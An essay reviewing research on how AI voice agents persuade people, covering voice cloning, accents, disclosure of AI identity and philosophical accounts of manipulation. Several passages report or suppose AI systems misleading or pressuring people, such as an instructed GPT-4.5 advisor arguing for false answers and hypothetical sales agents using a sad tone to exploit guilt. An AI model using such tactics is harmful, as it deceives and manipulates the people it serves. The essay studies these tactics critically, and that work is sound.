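Nobody in these experiments had to make a decision, and the change in ratings might not affect one, for several reasons. How dominant a voice sounds has little bearing on whether a caller needs team permissions. A dominant voice could also make the agent seem authoritative to some callers and pushy to others. And each listener rated 92 recordings for a single trait, which would make anyone attentive to differences in pitch, whereas a caller hears one voice and is probably thinking about the price.

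Even if dominance helps, little of the effect may reach the final choice. A change of 0.53 points is about 0.3 standard deviations. If a tenth of that carried over to the choice of Pro, the lower voice would raise the share of users choosing Pro from 40% to about 41.5%. A study would need roughly 17,000 people per group to detect that increase.

### Real calls to customers

Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, report five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. No voice was best in all circumstances. The apparent age of the voice had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Gentle and stern voices did better than coquettish ones, and statements worked better than questions or rhetorical phrasing.

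If the calls were split evenly between the five experiments, comparing two equal groups in one experiment could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.04 standard deviations, or about one percentage point if one customer in ten says yes. The lack of an overall age effect in these calls is therefore stronger evidence about customers' behaviour than the ratings of imagined purchases are.

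The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came at a weekend. This fits the idea that a voice has to suit the situation. But with so many combinations, some will look successful by chance, so a company should retest a promising match before relying on it.

In debt collection, gender stereotypes can lead to opposite predictions about which voice works better. A collector has to be assertive, so role congruity theory seems to favour a male voice. But Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted in *Does Bot Gender Matter?* that female voices would do better, because a male voice might seem threatening to borrowers who already feel under pressure. In 5,136 automated calls for Chinese credit card companies, the odds of a promise to repay were 28.3% higher with a female voice. Since 52% of all borrowers promised, this means roughly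 54% did so with a female voice and 48% with a male one. Borrowers also interrupted female voices less often and used fewer negative words with them.

The companies and their designers chose the voices, so something else about the calls may explain part of the difference. Guo and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing calls within the same product line, where both voices used the same script. A bigger problem is that the study had only 20 combinations of product line and voice, 15 with fewer than 300 connected calls, so a few unusually pleasant female voices could have produced much of the effect. The researchers adjusted for pitch, pace and loudness, but those features don't capture everything that makes a voice pleasant.

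The 6-point increase was also in promises to pay, not in payments. In the debt-collection study by Choi and colleagues, borrowers were less likely to keep promises they made to an AI, so repayments could have increased by less.

### Accents

An accent can make an agent sound local, educated or foreign. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people preferred agents that shared their linguistic background and credited them with more expertise, even when the agents performed identically. But prestige can outweigh similarity, as when some Americans find a British accent more credible than their own. Liu (2026) is studying whether preferences for accent and gender weaken when a voice is clearly synthetic.

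Advertisers are already interested in AI voices with regional accents. ExchangeWire's *AI audio ads match human voiceovers regional AI accents amplify impact* (2026) describes an industry study in which 3,000 people in the UK heard advertisements for two household brands. Some heard a neutral human or AI voice, and others heard an AI voice with a Geordie, Scottish, Yorkshire or Welsh accent. The headline result favours the regional accents. However, Azerion, one of the companies behind the study, has a commercial interest in audio advertising, and an advertisement with more impact does not necessarily sell more.

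Independent research on food gives a reason for doubt. *Tasting Accents* (2026) tested spoken descriptions in four Swedish accents across three studies with 805 participants. Some participants tasted sandwiches or dried sausages, and others looked at pictures of regional dishes. The accent changed what people thought of the speaker, but not how much they liked the food or wanted to try it. The same gap between perception and decision could limit the effect of a dominant voice. The result might be different for a product that listeners cannot judge for themselves, because a caller who has never used Pro has to rely more on the agent than a person eating a sausage has to rely on the speaker.

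### Voices that resemble the listener's own

Similarity may have a stronger effect when it is between individual voices. The marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun used machine learning to measure how closely speakers matched their listeners in timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) reports that people pitching businesses on the television programme *Shark Tank* had more success with investors whose voices resembled theirs. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, campaigns did better if the speaker's voice was close to the average voice.

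These are correlations, and people with similar voices may also share a gender, an age or a background. The five laboratory experiments in Hyun's doctoral dissertation, *A Threat or a Promise?*, are better evidence. Listeners were more likely to trust recommenders whose voices resembled their own and to accept their recommendations, and some of these recommenders were AI simulations. On Kickstarter, an average voice was less of an advantage when the site's staff had endorsed the campaign, which suggests that people rely less on the voice when they have better information.

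An AI can also copy the listener's own voice. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray tested this with a money game, which is described in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. Participants phoned a number and read a consent statement aloud, which gave the researchers enough speech to clone their voices. Each participant then had $1.25 to keep or send to a partner. A partner who received the money could either keep $3.50 and leave the participant with nothing, or roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of getting $3.50.

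A roll was therefore worth 5/6 × $3.50 ≈ $2.92 to the participant on average. Sending the money made financial sense for anyone who thought the partner was at least 43% likely to roll, since 1.25 / 2.92 ≈ 0.43. Before deciding, participants heard a message in which the partner asked them to send it, spoken in either a clone of the participant's own voice or a randomly chosen voice. The clone made people significantly more likely to send the money.

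This is one of the few experiments in which changing the speaker's identity changed a decision about real money. The effect was larger when the cloned audio was clearer, and it worked partly by making the partner seem similar to the participant. But the stakes were low, and participants had almost no information besides the message. Accent or gender may also explain part of the effect, if some of the random voices differed from the participant's in those ways. The result does not show that a cloned voice could persuade users to buy Pro once they have read the price list.

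The method would be easy to use on a phone call, because callers provide voice samples whenever they speak. Jotwell notes that large technology companies already hold many such recordings. If Hyun's results hold for sales calls, a company could choose the most similar voice from an existing menu instead of copying the caller's voice exactly.

Copying the voice of someone the listener knows may not help an agent that isn't trying to impersonate that person. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) tested whether people's opinions of a familiar person carry over to a character with that person's voice. The effects were small and limited to certain traits. Listeners often focused on how artificial the voice sounded or how badly it matched the character's appearance.

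A familiar voice is far more useful to a scammer as false proof of identity than as a way to make a message more persuasive. Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026) describes a mother in California who wired $5,400 to a man who said a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter and who played a short recording of the daughter's panicked voice. The daughter was at work, but the mother believed the voice was hers, so it didn't need to be persuasive or resemble the mother's own.

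## Whether people notice the influence and whether disclosure weakens it

Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that it is trying to persuade them. It is an obvious remedy for impersonation, since the mother who wired $5,400 to a scammer would surely have kept her money if she had known that the voice on the phone was not her daughter's. It is less clear that disclosure protects callers from an agent that openly recommends Pro, because they can know that the speaker is an AI and still miss how it is persuading them.

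### Four things a caller may know

| What the caller may know | In the call about subscriptions |
|---|---|
| Identity | The speaker is an AI |
| Intent | It wants the caller to take Pro |
| Technique | It slows down for "Pro" and hurries through "Basic" |
| Effect | The caller would otherwise have taken Basic |

A one-sentence notice can cover identity and intent, but technique would take longer to explain. A company can't disclose the effect on a particular caller, because nobody knows what that caller would otherwise have chosen. Suppose again that an expressive voice raises the share of callers choosing Pro from 40% to 46%. If the voice puts no one off Pro, 40 of every 46 callers who choose it would have done so anyway. Most callers who deny that the voice swayed them would therefore be right, and the rest could not easily tell that they were wrong.

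Most experiments on disclosure deal only with identity, and their results conflict.

### Sales calls that opened with a disclosure

The best-known result comes from the field experiment on loan renewals in which AI callers sold as well as proficient human workers. In *Frontiers* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six groups. Proficient workers made sales calls to one group, inexperienced workers called another, and a chatbot with a tightly structured script called the other four. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), the chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the start of the call, after the conversation, after the purchase, or never.

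Disclosure at the start of the call cut the purchase rate by about 80%. The undisclosed chatbot had sold about as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones, so disclosure reduced its sales to roughly the inexperienced workers' level. Customers were curt with the disclosed chatbot, and their calls were much shorter. They also found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its script was the same.

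Late disclosure reduced purchases less than early disclosure, which suggests that early disclosure worked largely by changing the conversation. Customers who objected only to buying a loan from a machine could still have refused when told at the end, though some may have felt committed by then.

The size of the effect is out of date. Most of these customers had never used anything like ChatGPT, which appeared three years later, and Luo and colleagues found that customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly.

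A later experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller negative effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied calls to 11,000 drivers registered with a Chinese freight platform. A voice chatbot asked each driver about taking a load between two cities and left the price for a human to discuss later. In some versions, the chatbot introduced itself as an AI. In others, it used interjections and fillers such as "well" and "that, uh…". The table shows the change in percentage points from a version that did neither.

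| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −11.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 | +13.3 |
| Interjections, fillers and disclosure | +1.8 (not significant) | +15.0 |

Disclosure led some drivers to stop listening, but it apparently did not reduce the number interested in the load. The analysis covers the same 10,703 drivers for both outcomes, so those who dropped out were probably mostly people who would have turned the load down anyway. The margin of error for intention rules out a fall of more than about 2.5 points.

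However, the disclosure may have been too weak to matter. In transcripts that Xu and colleagues published, the chatbot called itself the company's "智能客服", literally "intelligent customer service", and then said it was the dispatcher. Some drivers may not have realized they were talking to a machine. The request was also small, since saying yes only led to a conversation about the price.

### Labels on written messages

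In experiments with written messages, labeling the source usually changes readers' opinions of the source more than their opinions of the subject. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They corrected factual errors in the arguments by hand. They told some participants that an expert AI model had generated the text, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and gave the rest no source.

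The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. The label therefore removed at most about a fifth of the effect.

That limit is slightly too low, because 31% of the people who saw no label already assumed that an AI had written the message. The label raised that share to 95%, so it changed the beliefs of about 64 people in 100. Dividing the limit by 0.64 gives a largest plausible loss of about 2.7 points, or a little over a quarter of the effect, which is still far smaller than the 80% fall in loan sales.

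The participants believed the labels, so the result isn't due to inattention. But the label called the AI an expert, which may have cancelled out some distrust. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm views, and collected the data in 2024. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

Other studies measured what people thought of the message or its source. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes a study in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI but were just as willing to use its advice. In another, people rated arguments labelled as AI-written as less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, but in Frantzi and colleagues' spoken debates, ratings of persuasiveness poorly predicted how far opinions moved. *People are skeptical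 of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that readers were sceptical of labelled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because they assumed that an AI had done all the work.

Studies of conversations give mixed results on whether disclosure weakens persuasion. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people knew it was an AI. By contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people on COVID-19 conspiracy theories, in which belief fell further among those who thought their partner was human.

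### Arguing less with an AI

Disclosure could even make an agent more persuasive, according to experiments that the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino and his co-author S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2026. In the experiments, which Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told them that their partner was either an AI chatbot or another participant, but an LLM instructed to argue against the participant's view wrote all the replies.

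People who believed they were talking to an AI changed their minds more. They also disagreed openly less often, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Arguing back makes people harder to persuade, because they have to come up with another reason for what they already think each time they reply.

Tomaino and Jung attribute this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less open to persuasion than humans, and many said it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded. People enjoy arguing partly because they might win, so there seems little point in arguing with something that can't concede.

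Three more tests support this explanation. When the researchers told people that the AI could change its position, people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The same happened when the researchers asked people to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when people received a single message that they couldn't answer, which fits the result for labels on written policy arguments.

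These tests are stronger evidence than a correlation between arguing and persuasion would be, because the researchers changed how much people argued. But the LLM replied to what each person wrote, so people who argued more also read different replies. Also, few people care much about when others exercise, while someone defending a political or religious belief may argue with anything that contradicts it. This could be why the experiments on conspiracy theories did not find the same advantage.

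### Why the results differ

Hang-ups probably explain little of the fall in loan sales. Luo and colleagues found that their result held after they accounted for hang-ups. In the freight experiment, about 85% of drivers responded when there was no disclosure, and disclosure lowered this by 11 points. If the people who dropped out of a sales call were as likely to buy as everyone else, a loss of that size would reduce sales by about an eighth, far less than the four-fifths fall in loan sales.

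How people behave during the conversation is a better explanation. When told they were talking to a chatbot, the loan customers were curt and Tomaino's participants argued less. Both groups put less into the conversation, but the consequences were opposite. According to Choi and colleagues, the loan customers decided within a minute, so a curt customer could refuse before hearing much about the loan. Participants in an experiment stay to the end and take in the AI's arguments without preparing their own.

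Distrust of the seller probably contributed too. Someone taking a loan depends on the caller to describe the terms correctly, and the customers thought the disclosed chatbot knew less. Readers of a policy argument depend less on its author because they can judge the reasons themselves. But distrust alone doesn't easily explain why late disclosure did less harm.

The difference between text and speech can't be the whole explanation, since the truck drivers also heard a voice and disclosure did not reduce their interest. Disclosure doesn't always reduce interest in commercial settings either. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment in which consumers responded better to advertisements that disclosed ChatGPT's involvement. But advertisements are one-way messages, and neither experiment had a machine offer anyone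 a loan.

The outcome measured may also matter, because taking out a loan has consequences that agreeing with a policy does not. No experiment has varied the outcome, the medium and the disclosure together. The most plausible explanation is that disclosure weakens persuasion most when people can leave the conversation, know little about what the AI can do and have to trust it with money. Of these three conditions, only people's familiarity with AI has clearly changed since 2019.

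### Knowing that the agent wants to persuade

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested the effects of a speaker's identity and intent separately. They surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK in February and March 2026. Each person named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The conversation would be with either a human or an AI chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade. The table shows how each feature changed average answers on seven-point scales.

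| Judgement | Persuading, not informing (US / UK) | AI, not human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | +0.02* / −0.03* |
| Threat to one's freedom to decide | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Avoiding campaigns in future | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

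*Not statistically significant.

People objected to both the intent to persuade and the use of AI, but for different reasons. The intent mainly made them feel pressured, while the use of AI struck them more as an improper way to campaign. The researchers had expected the combination to provoke a stronger objection than the two separate objections added together. Instead, the combined objection equaled that sum in the US, and the two objections partly overlapped in the UK.

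The use of AI did not make people less willing to take part, which seems to conflict with the finding that some drivers stopped responding. But these participants only imagined a conversation, and agreeing to an imaginary one takes no effort. The experiment also did not try to change anyone's mind, so it shows how much disclosure hurts the campaign, but not how well it protects voters.

Knowing that someone is trying to persuade them could protect people by making them defensive. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch cite older research in which warning people about a persuasion attempt made it less effective. Van Zant and Berger's results are less encouraging for vocal persuasion. Revealing the motive made the television less appealing but did not measurably weaken the effect of the persuasive voice. Similarly, a notice that the company earns more when the phone agent sells Pro might lower overall sales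 of Pro without reducing the voice's effect.

### Recognising the technique

Few experiments test whether people protect themselves better once they can name a technique. Participants in the meal-choice experiment gave presentation little weight, but nobody had told them what to listen for.

MIT Sloan recommends training employees to recognise AI's persuasion tactics and to check its output outside the chat. The advice follows a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate an LLM's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer. Tomaino's experiments suggest that arguing back gives people more reasons for their own view, but it can also lead the AI to keep producing counterarguments. Checking a claim outside the chat, for example against a price list, avoids the argument altogether.

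### Learning from an adviser's errors

People might not need a warning if they could learn from experience which agents to ignore. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them by text with an "advisor", GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. After each conversation, students could change their answer and then learned the correct one.

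In the first four conversations, the advisor was either always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

| Advisor's record so far | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students learned from the feedback, but an advisor that had been wrong all four times still influenced them. More of them adopted its answer than the roughly 40% expected if they had switched only by chance. The advisor also persuaded students of false answers at least as easily as true ones.

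Without feedback, the learning disappeared. In a summary of their experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who got feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. People without feedback followed the right assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%, with no reliable difference between the two rates. These percentages are lower than those in the first experiment, probably because some later experiments ended with a question people felt sure about.

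The instructions had warned students that the advisor "may not always be correct" and told them to think critically. Many chatbots carry a similar notice, but in this experiment it was less effective than learning the right answer.

Students also had trouble telling whether the advisor's errors were deliberate. Those with the always-wrong advisor noticed that it was often wrong, but on seven-point scales they rated honest error (5.7) almost as likely as instructions to mislead (5.9). A caller who finds a mistake in the phone agent's description of Pro may likewise excuse a sales tactic as a glitch.

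The conversations lasted just over a minute on average, and the students had nothing to lose by being wrong. People might be more careful with their own money, but they rarely get such quick or clear feedback in ordinary life. A customer who buys Pro may learn within a month that nobody uses the team permissions, but will never find out how Basic would have worked.

### Disclosure and realistic voices

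On this evidence, a notice that the speaker is an AI should prevent some impersonation and let people who dislike such calls leave. It is unlikely to make those who stay much harder to persuade, and it may lead some of them to argue less. Disclosure could protect people more by restraining the companies that must disclose. A campaign that loses goodwill by using AI, or a lender that fears losing sales, has a reason to use a human instead, but it has just as much reason to stay silent or disclose late if nobody stops it.

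A notice might do more if it also stated the seller's interest and invited the caller to disagree, because it would make the intent to persuade clear and encourage people to argue back. Researchers have tested parts of this idea separately, but they have not tested such a notice on a real sales call.

Realistic voices make disclosure more necessary, since callers can no longer reliably tell by ear that the speaker is a machine. They may also make disclosure less effective. If Nass and Moon are right that people respond socially to machines while knowing what they are, a caller could hear the notice, believe it and still react to a warm voice a few seconds later. The freight experiment is weak evidence for this, because a disclosed chatbot that said "uh" did at least as well as an undisclosed one that didn't. But those fillers would appear in a transcript, so they partly changed the wording,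 and the voice was several years older than GPT‑Live.

The political phone calls with male and female voices can't answer the question, because every participant knew in advance that the caller was an AI. An experiment would have to test a realistic voice and an obviously synthetic one, each with and without a notice, keep the words otherwise the same, and record what people buy. By the earlier calculation, it would need about 8,500 people to detect a 6-percentage-point difference in the notice's effect between the two voices. It should also vary the length of the call, since people may remember the notice after one minute but forget it after ten.

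## When a persuasive voice becomes manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between giving people reasons and forcing them. A tone of voice usually does neither, so it falls where their accounts differ most. Some think manipulation has to be hidden, so a company could avoid it by having its phone agent tell callers that it is an AI and is trying to sell them Pro. Others would still accuse the company of manipulation.

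Three examples show the differences. A voice assistant asks a user for permission to share their location and changes its pace on the word "Accept" because the developer found that this makes more people agree. A health coach encourages a user to walk every day in a warm voice that the user picked from a menu. A sales agent sounds sad whenever a caller hesitates, which increases purchases.

The effects of the changed pace and the sad tone are assumptions. Changing the pace of one word had no clear effect on permission requests, and Zhang et al. and Pias et al. found mixed results for emotional voices.

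### Influence that people don't notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that interferes with someone's decision. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's ability to choose, and coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but in both cases they know they are being influenced.

Persuasion becomes manipulation when people are unaware of the influence, regardless of whether they choose well. Suppose someone loves martinis but should not drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of this person are not manipulating them, because the temptation is obvious. But if other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person stays sober as a result, those friends have manipulated them, even though the person agrees that not drinking was the better choice.

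An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess why it is there and roughly how it works. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. Smokers would then wrongly assume that the pictures were there for their health.

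On this account, manipulation must also be intentional and must succeed, so the assistant has not manipulated anyone if the changed pace doesn't alter their choice. Because it is hard to find out what changed a person's mind, Susser and colleagues focus on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A developer that changes the pace after seeing acceptance rise in its own tests would be using such a practice.

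### Influence that corrupts a decision

Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, covers very little if taken literally, as the philosopher Robert Noggle explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It would include an imaginary subliminal advertisement that made people buy a drink without any thought, but not a guilt trip, because the target still thinks about what to do, as do people who hear any of the three voices.

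Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. On this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. In 2025 Noggle extended the account, arguing that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's own better judgement. This is meant to cover open pressure. A parent who gives in to a nagging teenager and buys a new phone may have no false beliefs, but still does something the parent thinks is unwise. Critics doubt that all manipulative pressure works this way.

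A third approach identifies manipulation by whether it exploits a weakness in the target. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. *Online Manipulation* treats exploiting weaknesses only as the usual means of hidden influence, but *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also by Susser and colleagues, makes it part of the definition of online manipulation. If a weakness is essential, the same sad voice could manipulate a caller who finds it hard to say no but only annoy other callers.

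### Influence that ignores people's reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often done openly. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see exactly what he is doing, but still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also points out an odd consequence of the view that manipulation must be hidden: a sales trick stops being manipulation as soon as the customer spots it. That view makes customers partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and may encourage governments to educate them instead of restraining sellers.

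Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it produces the desired behaviour, without caring whether it shows the other person reasons to behave that way. Manipulation in this sense is not necessarily wrong. Parents often influence small children this way, and Klenk suspects that it is often acceptable.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion in the outputs of AI systems. Both are likely to change what people think or do. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

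These definitions have an advantage for AI because they don't require anyone to intend the manipulation. Software could test many tones, keep whichever sells most, and end up using a sad voice that no human chose. Susser and colleagues require intention, so it is hard to classify this case as manipulation under their account. Klenk's idea can be extended so that designers are to blame if they did not care how their system influenced people.

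The definitions of rational persuasion and manipulation fit voices less well than text. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on text, although they list prosody among the features that can make an AI seem human. A warm voice provides no facts or reasons, so it is not rational persuasion by itself, but it isn't manipulation either if it leaves the listener's judgement intact. Conversations can also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. In one example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach cites proven health benefits while shaming the client's body.

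### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | Changed pace on "Accept" | Warm voice the user chose | Sad sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, if it changes choices | No | Only if callers don't see what the sadness is for |
| Induced mistake | Yes, if users overlook a reason to decline | No, if the encouragement suits the goal | Yes, if callers feel misplaced guilt or buy against their better judgement |
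| Exploited weakness | Yes, if it relies on a habit of accepting | No, because it helps the user overcome a weakness | Yes, if it relies on callers' difficulty in saying no |
| Careless influence | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| Manipulative AI output | Yes, if it is likely to exploit a bias and damage the decision | No | Yes, if it is likely to damage the decision |

The accounts come closest to agreeing about the permission request. Users hear the word "Accept" but have no reason to suspect that the developer chose how fast it is spoken to get them to agree. The main uncertainty is whether this technique gets more users to accept.

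The hidden-influence account and Klenk's account disagree most about a caller who recognizes the sad voice as a sales tactic and buys anyway. Susser and colleagues would say that this caller acted on a bad reason but still made their own decision. This view has some merit, since people are entitled to make poor decisions. But in Van Zant and Berger's experiments, revealing a speaker's motive did not measurably weaken the effect of a persuasive voice. If that also holds for sadness, a company could announce that its agent sounds sad because this increases sales, and keep the extra sales. The hidden-influence account implies that the announcement would end the manipulation, even though nothing else had changed. Klenk's account avoids this result. It is also easier to apply to a company, because internal records may show why the company chose a voice, but there is no record of what each caller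 noticed.

Klenk's account is less convincing about the coach. If the developer offers warm voices only because they get people walking, they seem to count as manipulative on his account, even though the user knows what the voice is for and wants the effect. Most people use "manipulative" as a criticism, though applying it here would be harmless if the word carried no blame.

### Voices that serve the user's own goals

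People often want to be persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues give weight management, educational coaching and learning new skills as examples. Dubiel and colleagues cite research on using voice assistants to nudge people towards saving energy, protecting the environment or searching for information. They also cite research in which some people were open to an assistant that helped them break bad habits. But none of these studies looked at how the sound of an assistant's voice affected its ability to nudge people.

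Good results alone do not make an influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend uses a manipulative tactic to prevent it. The friend may have done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. The health coach is easier to defend because the user chose both the voice and the goal.

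That choice does not cover every use of the voice. If the coach starts recommending a sponsor's vitamin pills in the same warm tone, it is using the voice for a purpose the user never agreed to. A coach can also harm a user without manipulating them, if the user's own goal turns out to be harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues note that advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight.

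A voice can also help people notice what matters to them. In the W3C standard's example, the voice slows down only for the price, which would make a caller less likely to miss it. This is still vocal persuasion, but it draws attention to a reason the caller has. If the developer slows the voice for that purpose, it isn't manipulation even on Klenk's account.

### Choosing a voice because it sells

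Defenders of nudges often argue that no presentation is neutral. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and even a surgeon who mentions both must mention one first. Similarly, every voice has some pitch and pace. If a company has to choose a voice anyway, choosing the one that sells the most may seem harmless.

The encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which Jones is riding a crowded underground train to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse aiming it at a rival. Likewise, a company has to give its agent some voice, but it doesn't have to pick one that makes callers feel guilty.

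The argument that no delivery is neutral is especially weak when an agent presents two options differently. An assistant must speak at some pace, but it doesn't have to say "Accept" faster than "Decline". The two options can't be presented in exactly the same way, since one has to come first, and English speakers usually raise their pitch on the first of two options and lower it on the second. But a developer can randomize the order so that neither option always has the advantage.

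The argument is stronger for the voice as a whole. People dress up for job interviews, and hardly anyone calls this manipulation, although a suit reveals little about how they will work. A company's pleasant voice could be similar. However, interviewers know that candidates dress up and can allow for it, whereas callers may not know that a company tested fifty voices and kept the one that was hardest to refuse.

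It therefore matters why callers buy more when they hear a particular voice. They may find it easier to follow and understand what Pro offers, or they may buy just as much from another voice because they miss the price. A company that looks only at sales can't tell these cases apart, and on Klenk's account, its indifference to why callers buy makes its choice of voice manipulative.

The company could find out by asking callers what they understood and by tracking cancellations. Suppose a new voice raises purchases from 40 to 46 per 100 callers, and cancellations from 4 to 7. If the original 40 buyers cancel at the same rate as before, three of the six extra buyers soon cancelled. This wouldn't prove manipulation, because some people may have cancelled for other reasons. But if the company saw these figures and kept the voice without investigating, it could hardly defend itself by saying that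 any voice must have some pitch.

### Dishonest anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. Kaminski, Rueben and colleagues (2017), in *Averting Robot Eyes*, examined how home robots could invade people's privacy and formulated a principle of honest anthropomorphism, under which humanlike features should not mislead people about what a machine is doing. A robot that shut its eyes while a camera in its chest kept recording would break this principle. Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger call such violations dishonest anthropomorphism, and in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* they classified the violations and the harms that can result.

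The blog column *Block that metaphor* (2018) contrasts two ways of thinking about a household robot, as an independent being or as an extension of its manufacturer into someone's home. The second fits the sad sales agent better, because the disappointment it expresses is part of a sales method, even though the caller seems to be disappointing a person.

Dubiel and colleagues cite research that applies the idea to voices. When a human salesperson sounds sad, the tone is some evidence of how that person feels, though people can fake it. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions, so an agent that seems to have them always risks deceiving people. The objection to the sales agent holds whether or not AI systems have emotions. If a developer programmed the sad tone to raise sales, callers would hear it regardless of what was going on inside the system, so it isn't evidence of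 what the agent feels.

Some humanlike features are honest. If an agent says "let me check" in a thoughtful tone while it looks up a price, the caller learns the real reason for the delay. A sigh when the caller declines can't be justified this way. El-Sayed and colleagues also accept that a humanlike assistant can persuade rationally, for example with factual arguments for greener transport.

A humanlike voice may influence people it doesn't deceive. If Nass and Moon are right that people respond socially to machines out of habit, a caller could be certain that the agent isn't sad and still feel guilty about hanging up. The caller would have no false belief to correct, but Noggle's account can still explain what is wrong, because the guilt doesn't suit the situation.

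### Why speech is hard to check

Listeners can't reread a sentence or see two prices side by side, so they have to remember the first price as the agent moves on to the second. Zhang and colleagues add that listeners tend to treat speech as ordinary social contact rather than as a system's output. Developers can also adjust a synthetic voice slightly without making it sound unnatural. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment often failed to notice the manipulation.

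Direct evidence that speech leaves people less informed is weak. Leschanowsky and colleagues found no clear difference in comprehension between spoken and written permission requests, but each person got only one short request. A listener would have to remember much more to compare three subscriptions with several features each.

Speech is also harder for outsiders to check. El-Sayed and colleagues propose training classifiers to recognise manipulative text and having testers try to provoke a model into manipulating them, but leave implementation to later work. A classifier that read only transcripts would miss the changed pace and the sad tone. An inspector would need recordings and have to compare many calls to find out whether the agent sounds sad only when callers hesitate.

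### Children, older people and lonely users

The clearest evidence of a special risk concerns people who want company. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Tam in which humanlike appeals worked particularly well on people seeking social connection. The study is not evidence about synthetic voices, and people who want connection aren't necessarily lonely. Still, it is a reason to take extra care with a warm coaching agent that is also allowed to sell things.

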